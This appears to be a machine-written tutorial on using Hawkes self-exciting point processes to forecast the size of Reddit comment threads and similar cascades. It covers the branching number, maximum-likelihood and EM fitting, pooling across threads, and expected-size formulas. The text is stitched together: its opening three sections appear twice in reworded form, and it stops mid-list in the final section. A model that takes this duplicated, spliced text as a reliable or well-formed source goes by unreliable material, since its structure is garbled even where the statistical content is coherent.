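# Forecasting the size of comment threads and other self-exciting cascades with Hawkes processes

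## What is a self-exciting cascade, and what does it mean to forecast its size?

A self-exciting cascade is a series of events in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The comments under an online post form one, because every comment gives readers something new to answer. The usual model for such cascades is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes* (1971). A forecaster can use the model and the times of the first events to calculate how many more events to expect and how probable each possible number is. O'Brien, Aleta and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying uncertainty in a predictive model for popularity dynamics* that such forecasts are useful because websites carry far more new content than their users have attention for and must choose what to show first.

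Hawkes processes have uses beyond comment threads. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) applies them to views and reshares on social platforms, to separate what people discover for themselves from what reaches them through sharing. Seismologists apply a modified form to earthquakes and their aftershocks.

### A thread as a tree

A comment thread can be drawn as a tree in which the post and each comment are points, and a line connects each comment to the post or comment it replies to. The post is the root, or seed, and the size of the cascade is the number of points.

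Most such trees are tiny. *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards* (Meagher and Friel, 2025) plots the trees for the 19 posts submitted to r/ireland, Reddit's Irish forum, during one half hour in April 2019. Eleven got no replies, and the largest tree had 12 points. Over six weeks the forum produced 38,616 posts and 79,171 comments, or about two comments per post, but few threads are close to that average. *Modelling structure and predicting dynamics of discussion threads in online boards* (Medvedev, Delvenne and Lambiotte, 2018) examined more than 150 million posts from across Reddit between 2008 and 2015 and found that tree sizes roughly follow a power law, which means that enormous threads are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

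### Why a Poisson process misses the bursts

The simplest model of random events in time is the Poisson process. Events arrive at a fixed average rate, and the gaps between them are independent and follow an exponential distribution. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) shows that this process has no memory, so the chance of waiting another half hour does not depend on how long the wait has already lasted. At two comments an hour, that chance is e⁻¹, about 37%, whether the last comment came a minute ago or yesterday. This doesn't fit online arguments, where a comment a minute ago is a good reason to expect another.

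Letting the rate vary with the time of day solves part of the problem. Activity on r/ireland peaks around 12:30 and is lowest between 04:00 and 06:00, and a Poisson process with a time-varying rate can follow that pattern. But the modeller still sets the rate in advance, so a provocative comment cannot raise it, and the forecast for the next hour is the same after two comments as after forty.

In direct comparisons, self-exciting models perform better than models without self-excitation, at least where activity is bursty. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) fits a Hawkes process to the times at which users repeatedly share material about the same conspiracy theory. The Hawkes process scored much better than both the constant-rate and the time-varying Poisson process on the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters.

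The evidence from Reddit is more mixed. Medvedev and colleagues took each pair of successive gaps g₁ and g₂ between comments in a thread, computed 3((g₂ − g₁)/(g₂ + g₁))², and averaged the results. A Poisson process gives a value of 1 on average, even if its rate changes slowly. The average was close to 1 for large threads and further from 1 for small ones. I would not conclude from this that large threads are Poisson processes.

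## What is a self-exciting cascade, and what does it mean to forecast its size?

A self-exciting cascade is a set of events in time in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Comments under an online post are an example, because each comment gives readers something new to answer. The usual model is the Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes* (1971). Given the times of the first events, a forecaster can use the model to estimate how many more to expect and how probable each possible number is. Such forecasts are useful because websites carry far more new content than their users have attention for and must choose what to show first, as O'Brien, Aleta and colleagues explain in *Quantifying uncertainty in a predictive model for popularity dynamics* (2020).

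Hawkes processes are also used to model cascades other than comment threads. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) applies them to views and reshares on social platforms, separating what people discover for themselves from what reaches them through sharing. Seismologists use a modified form to model earthquakes and their aftershocks.

### A thread as a tree

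A comment thread forms a tree. The post is the root, or seed, and each comment is a point joined by a line to the post or comment it answers. The size of the cascade is the number of points, including the post.

Most such trees are tiny. Meagher and Friel (2025), in *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards*, drew the trees for 19 posts submitted during one half hour in April 2019 to r/ireland, the Irish forum on the discussion site Reddit. Eleven of the posts drew no reply, and the largest tree had 12 points. Over six weeks the forum produced 38,616 posts and 79,171 comments, about two comments per post, but that average describes few of the threads well. Medvedev, Delvenne and Lambiotte (2018), in *Modelling structure and predicting dynamics of discussion threads in online boards*, examined more than 150 million posts across Reddit from 2008 to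 early 2015 and found that tree sizes roughly follow a power law, so enormous threads are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

### Why a Poisson process misses the bursts

The simplest model of random events in time is the Poisson process, in which events arrive at a fixed average rate and the gaps between them are independent and exponentially distributed. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) shows that this process has no memory, so the chance of waiting at least another half hour does not depend on how long the wait has already lasted. At two comments an hour, that chance is e⁻¹, or about 37%, whether the last comment came a minute ago or yesterday. In a real thread, another comment is more likely to arrive soon if the last one came a minute ago than if it came yesterday.

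A Poisson process whose rate varies with the time of day solves part of the problem. It can follow the daily rhythm of r/ireland, where activity peaks around 12:30 and is lowest between 04:00 and 06:00. But the modeller still sets the rate in advance, so a provocative comment cannot raise it, and the forecast for the next hour is the same after two comments as after forty.

When activity is bursty, self-exciting models fit better than Poisson models in direct comparisons. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) fits a Hawkes process to the times at which users repeatedly share material about the same conspiracy theory. The Hawkes process scored much better than both constant-rate and time-varying Poisson processes on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

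The evidence from Reddit is more mixed. Medvedev and colleagues computed 3((g₂ − g₁)/(g₂ + g₁))² for each pair of successive gaps g₁ and g₂ between comments in a thread, then averaged the results. A Poisson process gives a value of about 1, even if its rate changes slowly. The values for large threads were close to 1, while those for small threads were further from it. Large threads may still not be Poisson processes, because when dozens of branches are active at once, their replies interleave, and neighbouring gaps can look random even though the overall rate depends on how many comments have come before.

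Bursts alone do not prove self-excitation. Hawkes pointed out that a process whose rate varies randomly for outside reasons can have the same average rate and the same correlations between events as a self-exciting one, so no test based on those statistics can tell them apart. For example, a news story that draws many people to a thread could produce much the same pattern of comments as a lively argument. Threads are an unusually good case for distinguishing the two because the site records which comment each reply answers.

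### The Hawkes intensity

The central quantity is the intensity λ(t), the expected number of events per unit of time at time t, given everything that has happened so far. In a Hawkes process it has the form

λ(t) = μ(t) + ξ Σ φ(t − τᵢ)

where the sum runs over all comments made before t, at times τ₁, τ₂ and so on.

The background rate μ(t) is the part of the intensity that earlier comments do not cause. In a thread, it is the rate of direct replies to the post. The memory kernel φ is the probability density of the time between a comment and a reply to it, so it integrates to 1. It usually falls steadily, but it can rise again. For example, comments made on r/ireland just after midnight get a second wave of replies between 08:00 and 10:00, when people wake up. The branching number ξ is the average number of direct replies to a comment. Other authors write it as n* or η and call it the branching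 ratio.

An example with numbers from a simulation by O'Brien and colleagues shows how the parts combine. Let the unit of time be an hour, the background rate a constant 0.1 and ξ = 0.8. The kernel starts at 1/3 and falls by about 28% every hour, so the average delay is three hours. Each comment then raises the intensity by 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27, and this increase fades at the same rate as the kernel. Suppose comments arrive after one, two and three hours, and then none arrive for three hours.

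| Hour | Event | λ just before | λ just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Post appears | – | 0.10 |
| 1 | First comment | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Second comment | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Third comment | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 6 | None | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Each increase adds to what remains of the earlier ones. Three comments in quick succession raise the intensity to seven times the background rate, and it then falls by more than half over three hours without comments.

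In Hawkes and Chen (2021), *Hawkes過程の個人史* (A Personal History of Hawkes Processes), Hawkes recalls that "the motivation was purely mathematical", although many articles say he invented the process to describe earthquakes. His 1971 paper suggests some uses, including computers, epidemics and the firing of neurons. The first practical application came in 1973, when Hawkes and a doctoral student analysed earthquake data. Few people outside seismology took notice for decades. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' obituary, *Alan Hawkes* (2024), the 1971 paper received fewer than 100 citations up to 2000 and more than 2,400 from 2001 to early 2024.

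### The same process as a family tree

Hawkes and Oakes gave a second, equivalent description of the model in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process* (1974). Some events are immigrants, which arrive from outside at the background rate. Every event, whether an immigrant or an offspring, then produces offspring of its own.

For a thread, this means the seed post draws direct replies at rate μ(t), and a comment made at time τᵢ draws its own replies at rate ξφ(t − τᵢ), independently of the other comments. These rates add up to λ(t). In the example above, the intensity just before the third comment was 0.43, of which the post contributed 0.10, the first comment 0.14 and the second 0.19. So the third comment had a 23% chance of being a reply to the post, a 32% chance of being a reply to the first comment and a 45% chance of being a reply to the second.

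Independence is what makes forecasting tractable. A forecaster can work out the future of each branch separately and add the results.

Giving the seed its own rate suits Reddit, where users see the post before the comments. Medvedev and colleagues found that posts draw more replies than comments do, with a different pattern of delays. In a retweet cascade, by contrast, the original tweet is the only immigrant, and modellers usually assume that it attracts retweets by the same rule as every later retweet.

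The standard model assumes that the number of replies to a comment follows a Poisson distribution with mean ξ, which fits real threads poorly. Reply counts on r/ireland vary more than this predicts, with a few posts and comments drawing many replies and most drawing few or none. Meagher and Friel compare this to superspreading in epidemics. If the model has the right average number of replies, its expected cascade size is still right, but its range of plausible sizes is too narrow.

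### Why the branching number must stay below 1

Start from a single comment. On average it draws ξ direct replies, those replies draw ξ² between them, the next generation has ξ³, and so on. Counting the comment itself, the expected size of its branch is

1 + ξ + ξ² + ξ³ + … = 1/(1 − ξ)

provided that ξ is below 1. The process is then subcritical. A branching number of 0.5 gives an average branch of 2 comments, 0.8 gives 5, and 0.95 gives 20. Near 1 a small error in ξ is expensive, since moving from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the answer.

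The r/ireland data allow a check on the arithmetic. Each of the 79,171 comments answers exactly one of the forum's 117,787 posts and comments, so the average number of replies is 0.67, and 1/(1 − 0.67) is about 3, which is indeed the average size of a tree. (That 0.67 covers posts and comments together, whereas ξ is for comments alone.)

At ξ = 1 the sum has no finite value. Every branch still dies out, but very rare, very large ones make the average size infinite. Above 1, a branch has some chance of never ending, and the expected number of events grows exponentially. O'Brien and colleagues exclude this case as meaningless for online discussions. Subcritical cascades always end, but their size has no upper limit.

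The expected size of the whole thread is finite only if the expected number of direct replies to the post is also finite. Call this number M, which is the area under the background rate μ(t). Each direct reply starts a branch of average size 1/(1 − ξ), so the expected final size, counting the post, is 1 + M/(1 − ξ). If the background rate is a constant λ0, the post keeps attracting direct replies at the same pace forever, so M and the expected total are infinite, however small ξ is.

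A short argument in the 1971 paper shows how fast the total grows. In the long run, the average intensity must equal the background rate λ0 plus ξ times itself, so it is λ0/(1 − ξ). With λ0 = 0.1 and ξ = 0.8, the thread gains half a comment an hour, or twelve a day, indefinitely. A constant background rate makes sense for earthquakes in a region, and it does little harm in a forecast of a thread's next few hours. It is the wrong choice for forecasting a thread's final size, because posts become less visible over time and μ(t) has to fall toward zero as they do.

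### What a forecast consists of

Forecasters watch the cascade from the seed until some time T, a period called the observation window. They then predict how many events will occur in the prediction window, which runs from T to T + r. In the simulation that supplied the numbers above, O'Brien and colleagues observe ten events up to T = 10, including the post, and forecast the count up to time 20. When r grows without limit, the forecast becomes a prediction of the cascade's final size.

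A longer observation window T gives more data for estimating the model but leaves less activity to forecast. Medvedev and colleagues tried windows of 4, 6, 8 and 12 hours on Reddit threads. After 12 hours, less than 20% of the activity remained, on average.

A point forecast is a single number, usually the expected count, and can be badly misleading on its own. For example, if the seed attracts replies just as any other comment does, with ξ = 0.8, the expected final size is 5. But the seed gets no reply with probability e^(−0.8), so about 45% of such cascades stop at size 1, and the rest average about 8.

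A predictive distribution avoids this by giving a probability to every possible count. The forecaster can use it to calculate a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future count with a stated probability. A 95% interval typically leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the distribution. These intervals tend to be wide for self-exciting cascades because the process itself is unpredictable, so a wide interval doesn't necessarily mean the model is faulty.

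A confidence interval describes uncertainty about a parameter, such as ξ, and can become very narrow with data from enough threads. A prediction interval for a future count does not narrow in the same way, because even someone who knew μ(t), ξ and φ exactly would not know whether anyone was going to reply.

The r/ireland study illustrates the difference. Meagher and Friel estimate, with 95% probability, that between 58% and 62% of posts fail to start any discussion. (Theirs is a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.) The estimate is precise, but whether any single post will start a discussion is still nearly as uncertain as a coin toss. Researchers often use these terms more loosely. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, call their prediction intervals "confidence limits" and compute them as if the parameters were known.

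## How are the background rate and the kernel estimated from an observed cascade?

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the background rate, branching number and kernel that make the observed comment times most probable. To find that probability, cut the observation window into very short slices of length dt. A slice contains a comment with probability λ(t)dt and stays empty with probability 1 − λ(t)dt, which is very nearly e^(−λ(t)dt). Multiplying over all the slices, taking the logarithm and dropping a constant gives the log-likelihood

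ℓ = Σ log λ(τᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

Rizoiu and colleagues reach the same formula by multiplying the probability densities of the successive waiting times.

The sum is large when the intensity is high at the times comments arrived. The integral is the number of comments the model predicts for the whole window, so raising the intensity during quiet stretches lowers ℓ. With a constant rate λ and n comments, ℓ is n log λ − λT, which is largest when λ is the average rate, n/T.

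In the earlier example, comments arrive after one, two and three hours, followed by silence until hour six. With a background rate of 0.1 and no self-excitation, the sum is −6.91 and the integral is 0.60, so ℓ = −7.51. Setting ξ to 0.8 raises the sum to −4.39, because the second and third comments now arrive when the intensity is high. It also raises the integral to 2.34, so ℓ = −6.73, a gain of 0.78.

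The integral should run to T, even if the last comment came much earlier. *Scaling Hawkes Processes* (Ko, Zhang and Holbrook, 2026) follows a common practice in stopping it at the last event, as does the formula for direct replies in Medvedev and colleagues. This makes little difference in a long record, but in a thread that has gone quiet it leaves out the time since the last comment. In the example, the best constant rate is 0.5 comments an hour if the integral runs to hour six, and 1 an hour if it stops at hour three.

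### The cost of the calculation

The integral is quick to compute because it equals the area under μ(t) up to T plus ξ Σ C(T − τᵢ), where C(T − τᵢ) is the share of a comment's replies expected by the end of the window. The sum of log-intensities takes longer because the intensity at each comment depends on every earlier comment. With n comments there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many comments take about a hundred times as long.

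The exponential kernel φ(t) = βe^(−βt), whose mean delay is 1/β, allows a shortcut. Let Aᵢ be the sum of e^(−β(τᵢ − τⱼ)) over all comments j before comment i. Then A₁ = 0 and

Aᵢ = e^(−β(τᵢ − τᵢ₋₁)) (1 + Aᵢ₋₁)

λ(τᵢ) = μ(τᵢ) + ξβAᵢ

The effects of all earlier comments fade by the same factor between one comment and the next, so a single running total can summarize the whole history, and the number of operations falls from order n² to order n. In the example, β is 1/3, which gives A₂ = 0.717 and A₃ = 0.717 × 1.717 = 1.23. The intensity just before the third comment is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.23/3 = 0.43, as before.

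According to Ko and colleagues, no recursion of this kind is known for the power-law kernel. Modellers often approximate it by a sum of several exponentials, each with its own recursion. Computing time hardly matters for a single thread of 200 comments, which has only 19,900 pairs, but it becomes a serious problem for large records such as the 412,376 acts of gun violence that Ko and colleagues analysed, which have about 85 billion pairs.

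### Fitting with reply links

When the site records reply links, as Reddit does, the log-likelihood splits into two parts:

direct replies to the post: Σ log μ(τᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ μ(t) dt

replies to comments: Σ log(ξφ(dᵢ)) − ξ Σ C(T − τⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the delay between a reply and the comment it answers, and the last sum runs over all comments. The background rate appears only in the upper line, and ξ and the kernel appear only in the lower one, so the forecaster can fit the background rate separately. Meagher and Friel note that knowing each reply's parent also reduces the computation to order n, since each comment's intensity depends only on its parent.

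Medvedev and colleagues fit the background with a Weibull curve, which can rise before dying away, and the kernel with a lognormal curve. To check whether one kernel could describe a whole thread, they grouped comments by whether they appeared within 6 hours of the post, between 6 and 24 hours, or later. A lognormal curve described the reply delays well in each group. A comment's depth in the tree did not significantly affect the delays either.

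The background rate is hard to fit early in a thread. Ten direct replies in the first two hours could be most of a small total that arrives quickly or the start of a large total that arrives slowly. The estimate of M, the expected total number of direct replies, is the number seen so far divided by the share of the curve before T, and early on that share is a guess.

For the branching number there is a simple formula if the kernel is known. Let m be the number of replies to comments seen by time T. The terms that contain ξ are m log ξ − ξ Σ C(T − τᵢ). Their slope is m/ξ − Σ C(T − τᵢ), which is zero at

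ξ̂ = m / Σ C(T − τᵢ)

*Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) uses the same ratio and calls the denominator the exposure. A comment that has had time to draw 30% of its replies adds 0.3 to the exposure.

The standard error of ξ̂ depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. The second derivative there is −m/ξ̂², so the standard error is ξ̂/√m. Since m is about ξ times the exposure ΣC, the standard error is roughly √(ξ/ΣC).

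### Late comments and truncated threads

Medvedev and colleagues instead estimate the branching number by dividing the number of replies to comments by the plain number of comments. For a finished thread the two methods agree, because every C is 1. But their forecasts use only the first hours of a thread, when the latest comments have had little time to draw replies. Dividing by the plain count treats those comments as if they had already drawn all their replies, so the estimate is too low.

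Suppose nine comments arrive at hours 1 to 9, the window ends at T = 10, and the kernel is exponential with a mean delay of three hours. The comment at hour 1 has had time for 95% of its replies and the one at hour 9 for only 28%. The exposure is

ΣC = 9 − (e^(−1/3) + e^(−2/3) + … + e^(−3)) ≈ 6.6

If ξ is 0.8, comments with this much exposure get about 5.3 replies on average. Dividing 5.3 by 9 gives 0.59, which implies an average branch of 2.4 comments, but the true average is 5.

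The standard error is √(0.8/6.6), or about 0.35, so an estimate of 0.8 is compatible with anything from nearly no self-excitation to explosive growth. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take an exposure of 320. Even 0.35 is optimistic, because it holds only if reply counts follow a Poisson distribution. Meagher and Friel allow for superspreading by giving the number of replies a variance of ξ + ξ²/ψ, where a smaller ψ means stronger superspreading. With ψ = 1, the median of the range they considered plausible in advance, the standard error rises to about 0.45.

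Sornette advises against correcting each comment separately, by dividing its number of replies by its own C, because the result varies wildly near the end of the window. A single reply to the comment at hour 9 would count as 3.5 replies.

The exposure method can give an estimate above 1, but the plain-count method can't, because the first comment in a thread must reply to the post, which leaves fewer replies to comments than comments. Sornette warns more generally against estimating the branching number from the fraction of events triggered by earlier ones. In simulated records containing a stretch with a branching number of 1.35, that fraction was typically 92%, which looks like a process just below the critical point. In a thread with nine comments, an estimate above 1 is usually noise, but it still makes the expected final size infinite.

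All of this assumes the kernel is known, and the estimate ξ̂ depends heavily on it. If five of the nine comments are replies to other comments, ξ̂ is 0.59 for a mean delay of one hour, 0.76 for three hours, and 1.06 for six hours.

Truncation also distorts the kernel estimate. No observed reply to the comment at hour 9 can have a delay of more than an hour, so the average delay among the replies seen so far is too short. Fitting ξ and the kernel together by maximum likelihood corrects for this. Substituting m/ΣC for ξ in the log-likelihood leaves Σ log φ(dᵢ) − m log ΣC, apart from a constant, and the second term penalizes fast kernels because they have a large exposure. Without this correction, the estimated kernel is too fast and the branching number is therefore too low, and both errors make the thread look closer to finished than it is.

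### Fitting without reply links

Many records contain only the times of events. The forecaster can then treat each event's parent as unknown and use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which repeats two steps. It first calculates the parent probabilities from the family-tree description, using the current parameters. It then updates ξ to the expected number of replies to comments divided by the exposure, and a constant background rate to the expected number of direct replies divided by T.

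For the three comments at hours 1, 2 and 3, a background rate of 0.1 and ξ = 0.8 give an expected 1 + 0.34 + 0.23 ≈ 1.58 direct replies and 1.42 replies to comments. Dividing 1.58 by the six hours observed gives a new background rate of 0.26, and dividing 1.42 by the exposure at hour six, 2.18, gives a new ξ of 0.65. Further rounds move the background rate toward 0.5 and ξ toward zero, because a plain Poisson process fits these three comments better than any amount of self-excitation with a three-hour kernel.

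Short records often favour a Poisson model even when the process is self-exciting. Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A new method for augmenting short time series*, simulated Hawkes processes and found that the Akaike information criterion tended to favour the Poisson model, which has fewer parameters, in the shorter series.

An EM iteration never lowers the likelihood, which makes the method more stable than standard optimisers. Ko and colleagues note that it still takes order n² operations, that it may stop at a local maximum, and that valid confidence intervals are not generally guaranteed.

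Rizoiu and colleagues recommend starting the search from several values and perhaps using several optimisers. If every run reaches the same maximum, it is more likely to be the global one, though this is not proof. With a constant background rate and a fixed kernel, the log-likelihood has no local maxima in λ0 and ξ other than the global one, so any others come from fitting the kernel's own parameters. Trying a grid of mean delays and fitting λ0 and ξ at each one is a reasonable precaution.

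### Nearly flat likelihoods

Sometimes the likelihood has one peak, but it is so flat that very different parameters fit almost equally well. Utkarsh and colleagues simulated six events over ten units of time, with a true branching number of 0.9. Their exponential kernel has two parameters, the jump in intensity after each event and the rate at which that jump fades. The branching number is the jump divided by the rate. When they varied the jump over a wide range while holding the branching number at 0.9, the log-likelihood changed by only about 0.8. A drop of 1.9 is the usual limit for a 95% confidence interval on one parameter, so six events provide very little information about how quickly replies arrive.

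In that example the branching number was easier to estimate than the speed of the kernel. Sornette finds a different pattern for bursts in which the branching number temporarily exceeds 1. If the kernel is exponential with an unknown mean delay, a short record determines the growth rate of activity well but leaves the branching number uncertain. The two are related by

branching number = 1 + growth rate × mean delay

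If activity grows by 10% an hour, a mean delay of three hours implies a branching number of 1.3, and a mean delay of six hours implies 1.6. We can tell from the record that the branching number is above 1, but not by how much. Recorded reply links help because they show the delays directly.

The choice of method also matters more when events are few. A simpler alternative to maximum likelihood counts events in short time bins and fits the counts by least squares. In simulations, *Parametric estimation of Hawkes processes based on ordinary least squares* (2026) found that maximum likelihood was consistently more accurate than least squares when the background rate fell from 5 to 1, leaving about a fifth as many events. The paper attributes this to maximum likelihood's use of exact event times.

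### Mistaking the background for self-excitation

Without reply links, the difficulty Hawkes pointed out in telling outside changes from self-excitation can badly distort the estimates. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) shows this with simulated financial data from a Poisson process whose rate changed over time. The true branching number was zero, but the fitted value stayed near 1 for almost all of the 14 years. A standard check of the fit did not reveal the mistake.

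*Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (2026) calculates how much self-excitation can falsely appear when a method uses only average rates and correlations. In its example, events arrive once a second on average, without self-excitation. The underlying rate drifts up and down with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each drift lasts about ten minutes. A Hawkes process with a branching number of about 0.94 has the same average rate and correlations. Its average branch would contain about 17 events, although each branch in the example actually contains only one.

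A more flexible background reduces the risk of mistaking a change in the background rate for self-excitation. Sornette uses the likelihood to choose between a temporary rise in the branching number and a temporary rise in the background rate. When only the background had risen, the method wrongly detected self-excitation in fewer than 1% of simulations, but it could still give the wrong answer when the assumed mean delay was incorrect.

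Slow kernels make the confusion worse, because a reply that arrives days later looks much like a new direct reply. In *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, Herrera-Marín (2026) studies power-law kernels that fall off as t^(−1−γ), with γ between 0 and 1. For these kernels, the error in the branching number shrinks at best in proportion to T^(−γ/(2γ+1)), where T is the length of the record, compared with T^(−1/2) for ordinary short-memory kernels. With γ = 0.5, halving the error takes a record 16 times as long, rather than four times.

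Adding more exponentials to imitate the power law more closely does not solve this. Herrera-Marín shows that slow excitation and background can then be exchanged with hardly any loss of fit. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (2026) shows that, for heavy-tailed processes very close to the critical point, the background rate can be learned from a long enough record but the gap between the branching number and 1 cannot. That gap matters most to a forecaster because the average branch size is 1/(1 − ξ). Both results concern long-running processes without links, so they do not set limits for Reddit threads, but they are a good reason to use reply links wherever a site records them.

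### Pooling many threads

A single young thread rarely contains enough information for a precise estimate, so it helps to pool data from other threads. If all threads on a forum share one kernel and one branching number, the forecaster can add their log-likelihoods. The estimate of ξ is then the total number of replies to comments divided by the total exposure. Pooling about fifty threads like the one with nine comments would reduce the standard error from 0.35 to 0.05.

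Utkarsh and colleagues tested pooling on pain reports from 39 patients with sickle cell disease. When they fitted each patient's record separately, a Poisson process was the preferred model for 28 of the 39. When they grouped patients whose gaps between reports had similar distributions and fitted each group together, a Hawkes process was preferred for 36. In simulations, pooled short series gave estimates about as good as one unbroken series of the same total length. The researchers warn that pooling can give misleading results when the grouped series do not come from nearly the same process.

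Busy cases can dominate a pooled estimate. Potter, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset*, studied episodes of aggression among 70 young psychiatric inpatients with autism, one of whom accounted for about a quarter of all the episodes. They fitted the data in three ways:

| Method | Branching number |
|---|---|
| Same parameters for everyone | 0.899 ± 0.015 |
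| Separate parameters for each person | 0.717 ± 0.139 |
| Separate parameters drawn from a shared distribution | 0.742 ± 0.026 |

Complete pooling gave the most precise estimate but probably also the most biased. It implied that each episode leads, directly or indirectly, to about nine more, compared with about three under the shared distribution. Kanaster, Silva and colleagues (2026) found a bias in the same direction when they modelled the seizures of 407 people in *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures*. They showed that ignoring differences between individuals makes the estimated background rate too low and the estimated self-excitation too strong. Threads differ at least as much in size, so a few very large ones could distort a forum-wide estimate in the same way.

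The estimates also depend on which threads are used. Medvedev and colleagues evaluated their model on trees with at least 50 points. Threads that large are more likely to have had unusually many replies per comment, so an average over them would be too high for a new thread. Meagher and Friel include small discussions and those with no comments. A thread without comments helps estimate how many direct replies a post attracts, but it contains no information about ξ.

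The shared distribution in the third method acts as a prior, describing which values are plausible before the new thread's data come in. A prior can also come from general knowledge. Meagher and Friel give the branching number a gamma prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, reasoning that values very near 0 or 1 would make all discussions very small or very large. If reply counts are Poisson and the time of day has no effect, this prior is equivalent to having already seen four replies to eight fully exposed comments, and the estimate becomes (4 + m)/(8 + ΣC).

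For the thread with nine comments and an exposure of 6.6, the three estimates compare as follows:

| Replies to comments | Divided by 9 | Divided by exposure | With the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 1.06 | 0.75 |

The prior keeps the estimate below 1 in all three cases, but it also carries slightly more weight than the thread's data. In Potter and colleagues' separate fits, the results for participants with only one to three episodes depended strongly on the prior. A prior learned from many comparable threads is therefore much safer than one chosen for convenience, at least until the new thread has a few dozen comments.

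## How many more events should be expected?

The forecaster calculates the expected number of further comments by first working out how many direct replies the post and existing comments should still receive, then adding all the further replies those are expected to set off. Once μ(t), ξ and φ have been fitted, the only other data needed are the comment times.

### Direct replies still to come

Suppose a thread contains n events at time T, counting the post, and let aᵢ = T − τᵢ be the age of comment i. A comment draws ξ direct replies on average, and a share C(aᵢ) of them should have arrived by T, so it has ξ(1 − C(aᵢ)) still to come. For the post, the corresponding number is the area under the background rate after T. Together they give the remaining direct replies:

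R = ∫₀^∞ μ(T + s) ds + ξ Σ (1 − C(aᵢ))

The sum runs over the comments but not the post, whose replies are already in the first term.

The number of replies a comment has already drawn does not appear in R. In the standard model, reply counts in separate stretches of time are independent, so a comment with five replies has no better prospects than a comment of the same age with none. Superspreading changes this, because a comment that has already drawn many replies is probably one of the more attractive ones. If ξ = 0.8 and a comment has had time for half its expected replies, the standard model predicts 0.4 more. Meagher and Friel's model with ψ = 1 predicts about 0.3 more if the comment has no replies yet and 1.7 more if it has five. A forecaster who has the reply links can therefore use these counts to improve R.

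### Replies to the replies

Each new reply starts a subtree of its own. Let m_G(t) be the average size of a subtree t hours after its first comment appeared, counting that comment. It satisfies

m_G(t) = 1 + ξ ∫₀ᵗ φ(w) m_G(t − w) dw

The 1 counts the first comment. In a short interval dw at delay w, that comment draws ξφ(w)dw direct replies on average. Each reply has t − w hours left to grow, so its subtree reaches an average size of m_G(t − w). As t increases, m_G levels off at a value m that satisfies m = 1 + ξm, so m = 1/(1 − ξ), the same answer as adding up the generations.

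A computer can solve the equation for any kernel by starting from m_G(0) = 1 and moving forward in small steps, since the right-hand side depends on the subtree's size at earlier ages. Cui, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Renewal Hawkes Processes*, derive the same equation for the descendants alone and solve it exactly for the exponential kernel. Adding back the first comment gives

m_G(t) = (1 − ξe^(−β(1−ξ)t)) / (1 − ξ)

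With ξ = 0.8 and a mean delay of three hours, the average subtree has 5 − 4e^(−t/15) comments after t hours. This is 2.9 after ten hours and eventually approaches 5. A direct reply takes three hours on average, but half of the expected descendants arrive more than ten hours after the first comment because many are several generations removed from it.

Most subtrees finish much sooner than that. Daw and Goel (2026), in *On the Cluster Duration Distribution of the Markovian Hawkes Process*, found the first exact formula for the average time between the first and last comments of a subtree with an exponential kernel. In units of the mean delay, it is

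∫₀^ξ (e^(−u) − e^(−ξ)) / (ξe^(−ξ) − ue^(−u)) du

For ξ = 0.8 this comes to 2.14 mean delays, or 6.4 hours. About 45% of comments get no reply, so their subtrees have zero duration. The few large subtrees last much longer and contain most of the comments. Raising ξ to 0.95 quadruples the average size but only about doubles the average duration, to 13.6 hours.

### The long-run forecast

If the thread runs until it dies out, each of the R remaining direct replies brings an average of 1/(1 − ξ) comments, counting itself. The expected final size is therefore

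n + R/(1 − ξ)

Rizoiu and colleagues use the same two steps for retweets. Their version has no background term, because the sum includes the original tweet along with the retweets. They also weight each tweet by its author's follower count.

The forecast can depend heavily on the denominator, which is one minus the branching number. In one example, the model was fitted to the first ten minutes of a retweet cascade about a New York Times article. The cascade eventually reached 219 tweets. A power-law kernel gave a branching number of 0.92 and a forecast of 216, while an exponential kernel gave 0.997 and a forecast of 1,603. The first branching number multiplies the remaining direct retweets by 12.5, and the second by about 333.

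For a prediction window of length r, the forecaster has to allow for the time each new subtree has left. The expected total at T + r is

n + ∫₀ʳ [μ(T + s) + ξ Σ φ(aᵢ + s)] m_G(r − s) ds

The expression in square brackets is the rate at which the post and the existing comments receive direct replies s hours after T. A reply that arrives then has r − s hours left in the window to receive its own replies.

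### A constant background and an exponential kernel

O'Brien and colleagues solve this integral exactly for a constant background rate λ0 and an exponential kernel. If D stands for 1 − e^(−β(1−ξ)r), their result is

n + (λ0/(1 − ξ)) × [r − ξD/(β(1 − ξ))] + (ξD/(1 − ξ)) × Σ e^(−βaᵢ)

It has three parts:

- The first, n, is the number of events already seen.
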